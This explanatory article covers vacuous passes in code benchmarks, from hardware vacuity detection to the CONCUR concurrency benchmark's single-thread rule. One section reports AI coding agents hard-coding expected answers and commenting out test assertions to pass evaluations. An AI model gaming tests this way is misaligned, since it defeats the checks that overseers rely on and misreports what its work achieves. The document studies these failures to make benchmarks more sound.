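# Vacuous Passes in Code Benchmarks

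## What a vacuous pass is

A code benchmark is a set of programming tasks used to measure how well an AI model writes software. The model writes a program for each task, an automatic check decides whether it passes, and the model's score is the share of programs that pass. A pass is vacuous when the behaviour the designers wanted to test never occurred, so the check had nothing to find fault with. For example, a program that should have split its work among several simultaneous activities may have done everything in one. A proof of correctness may also succeed because the statement being proved required nothing of the program. In the benchmark's results, a vacuous pass looks the same as a real success.

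### From task to score

A task usually consists of a description in English, sometimes with code to complete, and a check, the automatic procedure that decides whether a program passes or fails. The benchmark software extracts the program from the model's reply, compiles it if the language requires it, runs the check in an isolated environment and records the result.

Much of this routine goes back to HumanEval, a set of 164 hand-written Python problems with an average of 7.7 tests each. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced it. Until then, researchers had mostly compared the text of a model's answer with a reference solution. Chen and colleagues objected that many differently written programs do the same thing, so they judged answers by running them.

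They also popularised the score pass@k, the share of tasks for which at least one of k generated answers passes. Simply generating k answers and looking gives a noisy estimate, so Chen and colleagues generated a larger number n for each task (200 in their case), counted the number c that passed, and computed

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

averaged over all tasks. C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers out of n, so the fraction is the probability that k answers drawn at random from the n all fail. With 10 answers of which 2 pass, pass@1 is 0.2, the plain share of passing answers, and pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or about 0.78.

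### Kinds of check

Tests are the most common kind of check. A test runs the program on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one, so a pass covers only the inputs somebody thought to try. Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) point out in *A benchmark for vericoding* that testing can typically show the presence of bugs but not their absence.

A program verifier can check a program for every input against a specification, a formal statement of what the program must do. The precondition states what must be true of the inputs, and the postcondition states what must be true of the outputs. One of Bursuc and colleagues' tasks is to add two binary numbers, each given as a list of digits. The precondition is that both lists contain only zeros and ones. The postcondition is that the result also contains only zeros and ones and that its value equals the sum of the inputs' values.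 The model writes the program and a mathematical proof that the postcondition holds whenever the precondition does, and a verifier such as Dafny, Verus or Lean checks the proof. The proof guarantees only what the specification states. If the postcondition had required only that the result contain zeros and ones, a program that always returned a single zero would have passed.

Benchmark designers sometimes use a model checker for programs with several threads, which are sequences of instructions that can run at the same time within one program. The steps of different threads can interleave in many orders, and some orders cause errors. Suppose two threads each add 1 to a counter that stands at 0 by reading it, adding 1 and writing the result back. If both read before either writes, both write 1, and one addition is lost. A test covers only the order that occurred on that run, and the bad order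 may be rare. A model checker explores all the states that the program can reach, up to some bound on depth or time, and checks each one for a violation.

The last kind is numerical comparison with a reference, the usual check for GPU kernels, which are small programs that run in parallel on a graphics processor. Kernels round their results slightly differently, so requiring exact equality would be too strict. According to *MKEvolve* (2026), an output passes in KernelBench, a benchmark for model-written kernels, if every element satisfies |output − reference| ≤ atol + rtol × |reference|. The designers choose the absolute tolerance, atol, and the relative tolerance, rtol. If both are 0.01, an element whose reference value is 100 can be anywhere from 98.99 to 101.01.

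### The parallel sum

Suppose a task is to add up a list of a million numbers using four threads. A sound solution gives each thread a quarter of the list and then combines the four subtotals. The designers care most about the combining step, where an addition can get lost. Their check runs the program and compares its total with the correct one. If a model writes an ordinary loop that adds up the whole list on a single thread, the total is correct and the program passes without combining any subtotals.

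The intended property is the behaviour or ability that the check is supposed to establish. Here it was that several threads can share this work without losing anything, which the loop never exercised. More testing of the same sort will not help, because the loop's arithmetic is correct and would still pass with longer lists, other numbers and any number of repeat runs. The designers lack a witness, a concrete execution in which the intended property is exercised and holds. In this case, a witness would be a run in which at least two threads contributed to the total and the total was correct. Counting the threads would be a start, and *CONCUR* (Huang, Mahmud and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of concurrent Java programs, does count them.

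In logic, "whenever A happens, B holds" is true if A never happens, because only an A without a B could make it false. In the parallel sum, A is "two threads update the total" and B is "no update gets lost". Programming languages follow the same convention. Python's `all`, which checks whether every item in a list meets a condition, returns True for an empty list. Ball and Kupferman's *Vacuity in Testing* gives the example of the rule "every request is eventually followed by a grant", which a system satisfies if nobody ever makes a request.

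Human programmers write tests with this fault too. *RTj* (Martinez, Etien and colleagues, 2019) searched 67 popular open-source Java projects for "rotten green tests", which pass although at least one of their assertions never executes. (An assertion is a line that makes the test fail if some condition does not hold.) It found 427, in 26 projects. One, in Alibaba's Sentinel library, looped over a list and asserted something about each item, but the list was always empty. Some of the 427 may still have checked something, since a single unexecuted assertion is enough for the label.

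*Doc2Harness* (Ge, Liu et al., 2026) uses the term "vacuous pass" for a code benchmark in which models must build a harness, the software around a language model that runs its tools and manages its files. The harness's file-reading tool must not follow a link to a file outside the workspace. To check this, the test searches the messages that the harness sends to the language model, and the harness passes if the outside file's text is absent. But the text is also absent if the reading tool is broken and cannot read any file. The benchmark therefore includes "positive controls", which are accesses that should succeed. The harness must open the same link through its command-line tool, to which the restriction does not apply, and its reading tool must follow a link that stays inside the workspace. If either control fails, the harness fails the test. Of the 328 tests, 130 have at least one control.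 The tests that need controls are mainly those for the absence of something, because a program that does nothing could otherwise pass them.

### Weak tests, hard-coding and tampering

Most published work on false passes concerns wrong programs that weak tests fail to catch, which is a different problem from vacuous passes. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes a task from Django, a Python web framework, in which the program has to hand a database password to another process as a string of text. The original test tried only a password that was already a string, so 25 model-written patches passed even though they left out the conversion to a string. The test did exercise the intended property, because the password code ran and the test examined its result, but the input didn't reveal the mistake. Adding a test with a number as the password exposes all 25 patches.

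Yu and colleagues strengthened the tests of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 repair tasks from real Python projects, and rejected 2,184 (19.78%) of the 11,041 patches that had passed. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and it dropped to fifth place. In *TestJack*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write new tests for each passing answer on five benchmarks and kept the tests that the reference solution passed. These tests refuted 34.4% of 4,487 answers. Such rates depend a good deal on the method. When Yao and colleagues applied the SWE-ABS procedure to three of the five benchmarks, their own audit agreed with only about half of its rejections. Neither figure is an estimate of vacuous passes, because many of those would also pass the strengthened tests. The serial loop, for example, would pass any further test of its total.

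Hard-coding is different again, because new inputs expose it. A model that has seen that the test list runs from 1 to 100 can write a program that returns 5050 without adding anything up. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave three commercial coding agents hard programming problems with most of the tests visible, and withheld up to ten tests per problem. On clearly stated problems, no hard-coded answer passed the withheld tests, though the serial loop would have.

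Tampering means changing the evaluator, for example by editing the expected answers or the script that runs the tests. Hamin and Edelman report in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, a post from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, that models working on SWE-bench Verified sometimes commented out assertions, and that at least 0.2% of the logs contained a success gained this way. A vacuous pass differs from tampering in that the check runs exactly as its designers wrote it.

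In practice, vacuous passes and weak tests can overlap. For example, a program may use four threads only for lists of more than 10,000 numbers, while the check uses lists of 100. The threads never start, so the pass is vacuous, but the program may be excellent, and the fix is a longer list, as it would be for weak tests. Ball and Kupferman distinguish between strong and weak vacuity. Under strong vacuity, the system cannot show the behaviour on any input, and something is wrong with the system or the specification. Under weak vacuity, the existing tests did not bring out the behaviour, so the designers either need more tests or have a case of strong vacuity that they have not yet recognised.

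Some hard-coding is also difficult to classify. Gabor and colleagues found programs that solve small inputs by brute force and return a fixed answer, such as 0, for large ones. Where 0 is usually right, these programs pass the large tests without computing anything. Claude Code produced three heuristic solutions that passed even the withheld tests. Gabor and colleagues class such programs as undesirable but do not call them reward hacking, the usual name for gaining a score in a way that defeats the designer's purpose. Tampering also produces a vacuous result in a sense, because a check no longer tests anything once the model has commented out its assertions. It still makes sense to count tampering separately, because locking the test files prevents it but does nothing about a serial loop.

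Whether a pass is vacuous does not depend on what the model was trying to do. A model might write the serial loop because it overlooked the word "threads", because it cannot write correct concurrent code, because a plain loop is often the better engineering choice for simple addition, or because it was trying to get an easy pass. The verdict is the same in each case, so it is not evidence for any of these explanations. NIST's *Background* page to Hamin and Edelman's post makes a similar point about cheating in general, that the validity of a measurement depends on whether a solution violates the evaluator's intent, whatever the model intended. A vacuous pass also does not imply that the program is wrong. If a specification requires nothing, every program, good or bad, passes it vacuously.

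### The effect on scores

Suppose two models each pass 60 of 100 tasks, but 2 of the first model's passes and 15 of the second's are vacuous. The first model has then demonstrated the intended property on 58 tasks and the second on 45, a gap of 13 points despite their equal scores. The second model might have managed some of those 15 tasks if the check had required it to, but the benchmark provides no evidence either way.

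The correction has to be made separately for each model, because models differ in how often they take the route that leaves the property untested. The precision of a check is the share of passing answers that closer inspection confirms as correct. If inspection finds no other faults, precision over both models together is 103 out of 120, or 86%. Scaling both scores by this overall figure gives 51.5 each, so the models remain tied.

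Scores that allow many attempts magnify the problem. Suppose a model gives 10 answers to a task, 9 of them fail, and the tenth passes vacuously. The task adds 0.1 to the model's total under pass@1 but a full point under pass@10.

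## Hardware specifications that hold because nothing happens

The term "vacuous pass" comes from hardware verification. Before a chip goes into production, engineers can write what it must do as a formula and run a model checker on a model of the design. If the formula fails, the checker produces a counterexample, an execution that violates the formula, for the engineers to study. If the formula holds, most tools give no further information. In 1994, while verifying a microprocessor, Beatty and Bryant pointed out that some formulas of the form "if A, then B" hold only because A never happens. They called this "antecedent failure", after the logicians' name for the "if" part. Beer, Ben-David, Eisner and Rodeh, of IBM's research laboratory in Haifa, extended the idea to other formulas in *Efficient Detection of Vacuity in ACTL Formulas* (1997), where they named the result a vacuous pass and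 showed how a model checker can detect it.

### A bus without requests

Suppose several components of a chip share a bus, a set of wires on which only one of them can send at a time. A component that wants the bus sends a request, and a circuit called an arbiter answers with a grant. The specification is the rule "every request is eventually followed by a grant". In temporal logic, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic, it reads

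G(request → F grant).

G means "at every moment from now on", F means "now or at some later moment", and the arrow means "if ..., then ...".

To check the arbiter, the engineers also need a model of its surroundings, called the environment, which determines when requests arrive. Suppose they forget to connect the request signal, so it stays at 0. The model checker finds no request in any reachable state and reports that the formula holds. It would report the same for an arbiter that never grants anything, because the environment alone guarantees the property for any design. *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (Gurfinkel and Chechik, 2010) makes this point about a similar case.

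Beer and colleagues' definition covers this case and others. A formula passes vacuously in a design if it holds there and some part of it can be replaced by anything without changing the result. On the bus without requests, "every request is eventually followed by a grant" passes vacuously because it would still hold if "grant" were replaced by "reset" or "power failure".

Nobody can try every replacement, but trying the hardest one is enough, because if the formula holds with that one, it holds with any other. The formula is easier to satisfy the more often "grant" is true, so the hardest replacement for "grant" is FALSE, a statement that is never true. Every additional request creates another obligation, so the hardest replacement for "request" is TRUE. In general, the hardest replacement is FALSE for a part under an even number of negations and TRUE for a part under an odd number. "If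 A, then B" means "not A, or B", so A is under one negation and B is under none.

This shortcut fails when the same signal appears on both sides. The formula G(p → X p), where X means "at the next moment", requires that once p is on, it stays on. Replacing both occurrences of p with TRUE gives "if true, then true", and replacing both with FALSE gives "if false, then false". Both hold in any design, although the original formula can fail. One solution is to replace one occurrence at a time. Another is to replace both with a new signal that may be on or off at any moment, and to require the formula to hold for every such pattern.

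Armoni and colleagues, whose work Gurfinkel and Chechik continue, had another reason to prefer the new signal. If "anything" means any formula written with the model's signals, then adding an unrelated signal to the model adds possible replacements. This can change the verdict on G(p → X p) from vacuous to non-vacuous even though the design behaves exactly as before.

### Witness formulas

The 1997 procedure begins only once the original formula has passed, because a failure already gives the engineers a bug to work on. The model checker then takes the smallest important part of the formula, here "grant", and replaces it with FALSE:

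G(request → F FALSE).

FALSE is never true, now or later, so "F FALSE" is false at every moment. "If there is a request, then something false is the case" can hold only if there is no request. The formula therefore simplifies to

G(¬request),

or "there is never a request". Beer and colleagues call the altered formula a witness formula, and the model checker now checks it on the same design.

The witness formula holds on the bus with the unconnected signal, so the original pass was vacuous. On a bus where components do send requests, the witness formula fails, and the model checker produces a counterexample, such as an execution with a request at the third step. Because the original formula holds in every execution, a grant must follow that request. The counterexample is therefore a witness for the original formula, and it shows the engineers a request followed by a grant.

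Current program verifiers use much the same technique. Certora's tool, which checks smart contracts (programs that manage assets on a blockchain), adds the line "assert false" to the end of each rule. No execution can satisfy that assertion, so if the rule still passes, no execution reached it. In Certora's example, a rule begins by assuming that the account with address 0 holds no tokens. The contract aborts on any request for that account's balance, so no execution gets past the assumption, and the tool can prove whatever the rule asserts next.

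### IBM's experience

Beer and colleagues reported that typically 20% of formulas passed vacuously during the first verification runs on a new hardware design. They said that vacuous passes "always point to a real problem", which could be in the design, its specification or the model of its environment. When engineers inspected the witnesses for formulas that had passed non-vacuously, they found a problem in about 10% of them.

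A witness can expose a problem even though the formula holds in it, because the formula may leave out something the engineers took for granted. "Every request is eventually followed by a grant" still holds if the arbiter gives the grant to the wrong component, but someone reading the witness might notice the error. If 100 formulas all passed on a first run, at IBM's rates 20 would be passing vacuously and there would be problems behind 8 of the other 80.

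These rates come from practitioners' experience at one company, not from a controlled study, and the word "typically" leaves open how much projects varied. They also describe first runs, when the model of the environment is most likely to be unfinished, so they do not estimate how many vacuous passes remain in a mature design.

A few years later, in *Vacuum Cleaning CTL Formulae*, Purandare and Somenzi checked 588 formulas on 88 designs, and 470 of the formulas passed. They then replaced each elementary statement in each formula, one at a time, with the alternative that made the formula hardest to satisfy. For 100 formulas, or 21% of those that had passed, at least one altered version passed too. The IBM method applies to 411 of the 588 formulas, and it flagged 34 of those 411, about 8%. That is well below IBM's 20%, but the collection included examples distributed with a model checker, and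 these had presumably been through their first runs long before.

### Which vacuities matter

The gap between 34 and 100 flagged formulas comes from a restriction in the 1997 method. Beer and colleagues allowed at most one side of each two-part operator to count as important, and they replaced only the smallest important part of the whole formula. In the request formula, they therefore tested "grant" but never "request". They argued that some of the other replacements did not lead to interesting vacuities. Ben-David and Kupferman's *A Framework for Ranking Vacuity Results* says that Beer and colleagues did not formally justify that argument.

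Purandare and Somenzi illustrate the drawback of the restriction with a floating-point multiplier that needs three clock cycles for each operation. Its formulas mostly have the form "if p holds now, then q holds three cycles later". Replacing q with FALSE gives "p never holds", which fails because p holds in the first cycle, so the IBM method reported no problem. In the more thorough check, however, 20 of the 24 altered versions of one formula passed. That formula required that if an operation starts and both inputs are valid, the output is valid. Purandare and Somenzi investigated these passes and found that the environment never set the multiplier's start input and that the top bit of the exponent could be wrong after an overflow. They also found that the output was always valid, so the formula did not need its "if" part.

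Purandare and Somenzi concluded that most of the vacuous passes they found led to better verification, but they presented one exception. In the dining philosophers problem, a standard exercise in concurrency, philosophers sit around a table with one chopstick between each pair of neighbours. The formula forbids two neighbours from holding the same chopstick, and it describes each philosopher as holding the left one, the right one or both. The model stores one bit for each hand, so some altered versions of the formula pass because a shorter formula about two bits means the same thing. They regarded such reports as noise worth tolerating for the bugs found elsewhere.

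Ben-David and Kupferman credit Chechik and colleagues with the observation that engineers often do not consider a detected vacuity a problem. Their example is a traffic light with the specification "whenever a car approaches, the light eventually turns green". Many traffic lights turn green at regular intervals whether or not a car is waiting. Replacing "a car approaches" with TRUE gives "the light turns green again and again", which holds for these lights, so the original formula counts as vacuous. Engineers may still prefer the original to this stronger formula because they often apply one generic set of formulas to many different systems, and in some traffic lights a car does have to trigger the green phase.

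Witnesses are easy to find for this traffic light, because cars do arrive and get a green light. The formula is vacuous only in the formal sense that one of its parts makes no difference. The bus without requests has no witness at all. The bus is the relevant model for code benchmarks, where the worry is that the intended property never occurred.

Shoham Ben-David, who co-wrote the 1997 paper, later argued for a narrower definition along these lines. In *Vacuity in practice* (2015), Ben-David, Copty and colleagues observe that engineers may wait a long time for vacuity results that don't interest them. They propose reporting only "temporal antecedent failure", a concept introduced in *Temporal antecedent failure* (2007). It extends Beatty and Bryant's idea to conditions that unfold over time, such as a request followed two cycles later by a confirmation. If that sequence never completes,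 whatever the formula requires afterwards goes unchecked. In their experience, this kind of vacuity always indicates a problem, and detecting it adds almost nothing to the running time.

The claim that vacuous passes always signal a real problem may well be true of the cases the 1997 method could detect, while many of those a wider search finds are harmless. The traffic light is consistent with this, since the 1997 method would have replaced only "green" and flagged nothing. However, both sides rely mainly on their own experience of what engineers care about, and the multiplier shows that a narrow search can miss real bugs.

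Ben-David and Kupferman prefer to keep all the results and rank them. They imagine a random execution in which each signal is on with probability 1/2 at every moment, and ask how likely the altered formula is to hold. A simple estimate works from the inside of the formula outward. A signal gets 1/2, and "not" subtracts the value from 1. F gives 1 unless the value inside it is 0, because anything that has some chance at every moment will happen eventually. G gives 0 unless the value inside it is 1, because anything that can fail at every moment will eventually fail. "There is never a request" therefore gets 0, and "the light turns green again and again" gets 1. The lower the number, the more surprising it is that the design satisfies the altered formula, and the sooner the engineers should look at that result.

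The ranking agrees with intuition on these examples, but it gives 0 both to a bus that never carries a request and to the multiplier's "The output is always valid", which may be exactly what the designers wanted. Ben-David and Kupferman suggest a refinement for such formulas.

Ranking was meant to help designers, who, Ben-David and Kupferman write, cannot get through all the information that vacuity checkers generate. They add that some tools report only particular kinds of vacuity so that users don't lose patience. Certora's *Rule Sanity Checks* similarly recommends starting with the basic mode, which includes the vacuity check, because some rules that the advanced mode flags are correct.

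### From formulas to test suites

If a model checker finds no request, the design cannot produce one, but if a set of tests produces none, other tests still might. Ball and Kupferman therefore had to distinguish strong vacuity from weak when they applied the idea to testing. *A Framework for Inherent Vacuity* describes a more extreme fault, a specification that every system satisfies vacuously. Some of the program proofs in recent benchmarks have this kind of fault.

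One of Ball and Kupferman's examples shows how weak vacuity can lead to a bug. A circuit must acknowledge each request in the same clock cycle or in one of the next two. The specification is a monitor, a small state machine that reads the circuit's signals step by step and gets stuck if the circuit breaks the rule. Three test sequences take the circuit through all its transitions, which makes them thorough by the usual standard of test coverage, and the monitor never gets stuck.

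However, the tests never use some of the monitor's own transitions. One is for an acknowledgement that arrives while no new request is coming in. No test can trigger it, because the circuit acknowledges only when a request is arriving. The vacuity is therefore strong, and it points to the bug, which is that the circuit never answers a component that sends a single request and then waits. All three test sequences missed this because they happened to send another request in time.

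For ordinary software, Ball and Kupferman treat the specification as a program that receives the input and the output and returns true or false. Tests pass vacuously if they leave some branch of that program untaken. The formal check replaces the code in a branch with "return false" and runs the tests again. If they all still pass, none of them took the branch. This substitution is the counterpart of replacing part of a formula with FALSE. In practice, marking each branch as the tests reach it is enough. Branches that reject an answer do not count, because reaching one means the tests have already found a bug.

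The sorting example uses a faulty procedure that goes through the list only once. It compares the first two numbers, outputs the smaller and carries the larger forward to compare with the next. On 4, 1, 2, 3 it correctly outputs 1, 2 and 3, then the 4 it has been carrying. It also sorts 3, 1, 2, 5, 4 correctly. The two lists exercise both outcomes of the comparison, so a programmer looking only at the procedure might stop testing there.

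The specification checks that the output is in order and that it contains the same numbers as the input. Suppose the code for the second condition has a separate branch for lists whose first and last numbers have changed places. Neither test takes that branch. To reach it, a tester needs a list with the largest number first and the smallest last, such as 3, 2, 1. The procedure compares 3 with 2 and outputs 2, then compares 3 with 1 and outputs 1, and ends with 2, 1, 3. (Ball and Kupferman give 3, 1, 2 as an input on which the procedure fails, but it sorts that list correctly.)

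The example depends on how the specification is written. A version that counted how often each number occurs would have no branch for swapped ends, so marking its branches would not have led anyone to 3, 2, 1. Untaken branches are good evidence that the tests left something out, but tests that take every branch can still miss the case that matters.

### Mutation testing

Vacuity detection is closely related to mutation testing, an older way of judging a set of tests. The tester makes small changes to a program, such as turning a plus into a minus, and runs the tests on each altered version. If an altered version passes, either the change made no difference to the program's behaviour or the tests do not check that behaviour. Model-checking researchers adapted this method to measure how much of a design a specification covers. They change the value of a signal in one state of the design and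 check whether the specification then fails, whereas vacuity detection changes the specification and leaves the design alone. *Static Coverage in Deductive Software Verification* (Tomb and Joshi, 2025) applies the same notion of coverage to program proofs, where code is uncovered if one could replace it arbitrarily without making the proof fail.

For the parallel sum, changing the specification reveals a vacuous pass that mutation testing would miss. Mutants of the serial loop that skip a number or add one twice produce a wrong total and fail, so the benchmark's test would score well under mutation testing. But mutation testing cannot reveal that the code for combining subtotals is missing, because there is no such code to change. The property is "whenever two threads update the total, no update gets lost", and replacing "no update gets lost" with FALSE gives "two threads never update the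 total". The serial loop satisfies that as well, so its pass is vacuous. This check requires a written property, and a test that compares two totals contains no statement about threads, so its designers would have to add one first.

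## Java programs that run everything on one thread

A test that only compares totals cannot distinguish four threads from one. CONCUR, which Huang and colleagues published in March 2026, instead uses a model checker to look for errors that occur when threads interfere with each other. A program with a single thread cannot make most of those errors, so the model checker alone would pass it. Huang and colleagues therefore added a rule that fails any program with only one thread, and their results give some idea of how often models write such programs. When they audited the passes by hand, they also found programs that start several unrelated threads.

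### From textbook to model checker

CONCUR's 43 original tasks come from Brian Goetz's *Java Concurrency in Practice* (2006), a standard textbook. The book mostly prints code fragments, so two of the benchmark's authors wrote a complete reference program for each task. Each program's main method, which runs first, starts all the threads the task needs. Huang and colleagues then had a Gemini model write three variations of each task description. They kept the 72 that passed a manual review, which brought the benchmark to 115 tasks.

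The prompt requires a concurrent Java 8 program in a single file, with a main method and only the standard library. It also limits the number of threads and repetitions, because the model checker's work grows quickly with both. If the program compiles, the benchmark passes it to the model checker, Java Pathfinder (JPF). According to Tech Briefs, JPF interprets Java programs in its own version of the Java virtual machine so that it can analyse everything a program might do, including the ways its threads interleave.

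To keep the search manageable, Huang and colleagues limited its depth and running time. They ran JPF on each reference program, recorded the depth of its longest path, and allowed ten times that depth for the models' programs. Their example configuration sets the limits at 360 steps and nine seconds. They acknowledge that the search may miss some errors because of these limits.

While JPF runs a program, add-on modules called listeners check for events such as two threads using a variable at once. CONCUR sorts their reports into seven kinds of error. A program passes only if it compiles and JPF reports none of these errors.

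### Twenty orders or one

The two classic concurrency errors are the data race and the deadlock. York University's *Concurrency* defines a data race as a pair of concurrent accesses to the same memory location by different threads, where at least one access is a write and nothing synchronises them. Synchronising usually means using a lock, which only one thread can hold at a time. In a deadlock, threads wait for each other forever. For example, one thread may hold lock A and wait for lock B while another holds B and waits for A.

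York University's example of a race is the lost addition again, this time in a bank account with a balance of 0. Two customers, each of them a thread, deposit a dollar, and each deposit takes three steps (read, add, write). The documentation of another model checker, ESBMC's *Concurrency and Context-Bounded Model Checking*, gives the number of possible orders for n threads with k₁, ..., kₙ steps as

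(k₁ + ... + kₙ)! / (k₁! × ... × kₙ!).

Two customers' threads, each with three steps, can run in 6!/(3! × 3!) = 20 orders. One customer finishes before the other starts in only two of these orders, which leave the correct balance of 2. In the other 18, both customers read the balance before either writes it, so one deposit is lost. When York University added a line asserting that the final balance was 2, Java PathFinder (JPF) found an order in which it was 1.

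The formula also explains why CONCUR limits the size of its tasks. Three threads of three steps each can run in 1,680 different orders, and two threads of ten steps each can run in 184,756.

If one thread makes both deposits, it has six steps, and the formula gives 6!/6! = 1 possible order. JPF explores that order and reports no errors. It could not have found a data race or a deadlock between threads, because both require two threads. "No interleaving contains a race" is true here for the same reason that "every request gets a grant" is true on a bus with no requests.

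Without a rule about threads, programs that avoid them would even be more likely to pass the check, because starting threads creates new ways to fail. Huang and colleagues print a sample JPF report of a deadlock in a thread pool, which is a group of threads that take tasks from a queue. Two of the threads are stuck waiting for another task, which happens when a program doesn't shut its pool down. The program may already have done all its real work correctly. A version that did the same work on the main thread could not have failed this way.

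### The vehicle tracker

Huang and colleagues give an example of the problem from a vehicle-tracking task. The model wrote a class called `DelegatingVehicleTracker`, which stores each vehicle's location in a `ConcurrentHashMap`, a table from Java's standard library that several threads can safely use at once. The class's methods look up a vehicle's location, change it, and return a copy of all the locations.

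The main method creates a tracker with two entries, vehicle 1 in San Francisco and vehicle 2 in New York, and then ends. It starts no threads and does not look up or move a vehicle, so most of the class never runs.

The method that changes a vehicle's location first checks that the vehicle exists and then writes the new location. If another thread removed the vehicle between those two steps, the write would put it back. The gap is harmless in this class because no method removes vehicles, but a reader has to work that out from the code. JPF explored no execution in which a second thread could run between the two steps, so it would have reported the same result for a tracker with a real fault there.

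To catch such programs, Huang and colleagues added a listener that records how many threads a program creates. A program with only the main thread gets the label "Single Thread" and fails, even if JPF has found nothing else wrong. In hardware verification terms, the listener directly checks whether the condition in the property "whenever threads run together, they do not interfere" was ever met.

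### How many programs the rule caught

Each of 23 models made a first attempt at all 115 tasks, which gives 2,645 programs. Of these, 829 passed, or 31.3%. Huang and colleagues break down the failures by model and give a total for each kind of error, but the totals do not match the models' figures:

| Error | Meaning | Published total | Sum over the 23 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compilation error | The program does not compile | 1,279 | 1,218 |
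| Deadlock | Threads wait for each other indefinitely | 68 | 47 |
| Race condition | Threads use a shared variable without proper synchronisation | 77 | 71 |
| Starvation | A thread never gets its turn | 0 | 0 |
| Uncaught exception | The program stops with an error it does not handle | 214 | 97 |
| No entry method | There is no public class with a main method | 74 | 35 |
| Single thread | Only the main thread runs | 23 | 41 |
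| Termination error | JPF or its environment fails before the analysis is complete | 81 | 130 |

The published totals are probably more reliable than the figures for each model. The totals add up to 1,816, the number of programs that failed, and the text also refers to 23 single-threaded programs, all of which Huang and colleagues inspected. The models' figures add up to only 1,639, and they include 123 compilation errors for Zephyr, a small open model that wrote only 115 programs. They are still the only information about individual models.

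If there were 23 single-threaded programs and none had any other error, there would have been 852 passes without the rule instead of 829, a pass rate of 32.2%. If there were 41 such programs, there would have been 870 passes, a rate of 32.9%. The rule therefore lowered the overall pass rate by 0.9 or 1.6 percentage points. These programs would have made up 2.7% or 4.7% of the passes reported without the rule.

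Those corrections are small, but they affect some models more than others. StarCoder2, an open model with 15 billion parameters, passed 4 tasks and wrote 7 single-threaded programs. Without the rule, it would have passed 11 and overtaken three other models. GPT-5, the top model, passed 89 tasks and GPT-4o passed 69, and each had one single-threaded program. Claude Opus 4.1, with 78 passes, and Gemini 3 Pro, with 76, had none. The zero for Claude Opus 4.1 is more reliable because its listed errors account for all 37 of its failures, while Gemini 3 Pro's account for only 28 of 39.

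Termination errors could matter much more among the strongest models. Huang and colleagues say that a program with a termination error may or may not contain a mistake, since JPF did not finish analysing it, but they count it as a failure because JPF does finish on the reference programs. Claude Opus 4.1 had 15 termination errors and GPT-5 had 4. If all of these programs were correct, both models would have 93 passes, closing the current 11-task gap between them.

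The absence of starvation is also hard to interpret. Huang and colleagues suggest that the programs were simple enough for every thread to get a turn. That may be right, but a listener that failed to recognise starvation would also have reported none. Running the listener on a program with a known case of starvation would distinguish the two explanations.

The newest models in these results, GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, all date from 2025. Huang and colleagues have set up a public leaderboard and plan to add other models to it. Some evidence on later models comes from Sonar, which sells tools for static analysis (examining code without running it). Carlsen-Phelan, in *GPT-5.5's biggest blind spot*, reports 170 concurrency bugs per million lines of Java written by GPT-5.5, compared with 470 for GPT-5.2 High and 69 for Gemini 3.0 Pro. Static analysis has an advantage here, because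 it can find a fault in the vehicle tracker's class whether or not any thread uses it. But bugs per line is a poor guide to how well a model handles threads, because a model that wrote only single-threaded programs would have hardly any concurrency bugs.

### Whether a thread-safe class is enough

Huang and colleagues judged that 19 of the 23 single-threaded programs were designed for use by several threads. They conclude that models often plan for concurrency and then fail to write the code that starts the threads.

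An engineer who needed a thread-safe vehicle tracker might well accept the model's class and delete the main method. The tracker is a well-known example from the textbook, which presents it as a class for other programs to use. *Code Listings*, Goetz and Peierls's index to the book's examples, titles it "Delegating thread safety to a ConcurrentHashMap". *Thread Safety*, a set of university lecture slides by Pallickara, presents the same class with its constructor and methods. Components like this normally leave it to the surrounding program to create threads. Java's own `ConcurrentHashMap` is successful concurrent code even though it does not start any.

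However, the prompt required a concurrent program with a main method, not just a class. Huang and colleagues say that every task explicitly requires several threads whose operations overlap, so a program that starts no threads has not followed the instructions. It would also be odd to use a model checker and then accept an untested class because it looks right.

The prompt therefore justifies failing these programs, but their failure is weak evidence about whether a model can write thread-safe code. The 19 classes may all be correct. For measuring that ability, "not tested" would be a more accurate verdict than "wrong", and reporting the two separately would be useful. Doing so would make almost no difference to GPT-5's score, but it would greatly change how readers understand StarCoder2's, because more StarCoder2 programs failed for having one thread than passed.

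### Threads that share nothing

Counting threads catches only the most obvious cases. Huang and colleagues inspected 115 of the 829 passing programs to find what it missed. Two of the researchers compared each program with the reference and checked whether its threads interacted through shared objects. They also checked it against a list of requirements from the prompt, such as the number of threads and the kind of synchronisation.

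They confirmed 106 of the 115, so the check's precision was 92%. In one place they call this figure recall, but recall is the share of correct programs that a check accepts. To estimate recall, they would have had to inspect programs the check rejected, including those with termination errors.

Nine programs should not have passed. Four sent incorrect values between threads, two ended their threads improperly, one had incomplete classes, and two had threads that did not interact. The two without interaction are vacuous passes. The four with incorrect values are ordinary wrong programs that better tests would catch. Their threads did work together, but JPF had no specification of the correct values.

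The program printed as an example of one without interaction was written for a task based on the class `ServerStatusBeforeSplit`. In the textbook, this class uses a single lock to protect two lists, one of a server's users and one of its current queries. Goetz and Peierls list it as a "candidate for lock splitting", because a thread adding a user has to wait for one adding a query, although the two lists are independent. The next example in the book gives each list its own lock. The class illustrates a problem that occurs only when several threads compete for the same lock.

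The model's main method submits two tasks to a pool of two threads. Each task creates a new `ServerStatusBeforeSplit` object and uses only that object. Each thread therefore has its own lists and lock, so it never waits for the other thread or reads anything the other has written.

The bank account example helps explain why JPF finds no fault. Suppose each customer has a separate account. Two threads of three steps still have 20 possible orders, but all 20 end with one dollar in each account. ESBMC's documentation notes that a model checker can save time in this situation. If two threads touch separate parts of memory, their different orders lead to equivalent states, so the checker can search one order for errors and skip the rest.

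York University's definition of a data race, which requires different threads to access the same location, helps separate the two kinds of vacuous pass. The vehicle tracker cannot have a race because it runs on one thread. The server program has more than one thread, but they never access the same location in its status objects. Counting threads reveals only the first problem, because the count would be the same for a correct version of the server program in which both threads used one shared object.

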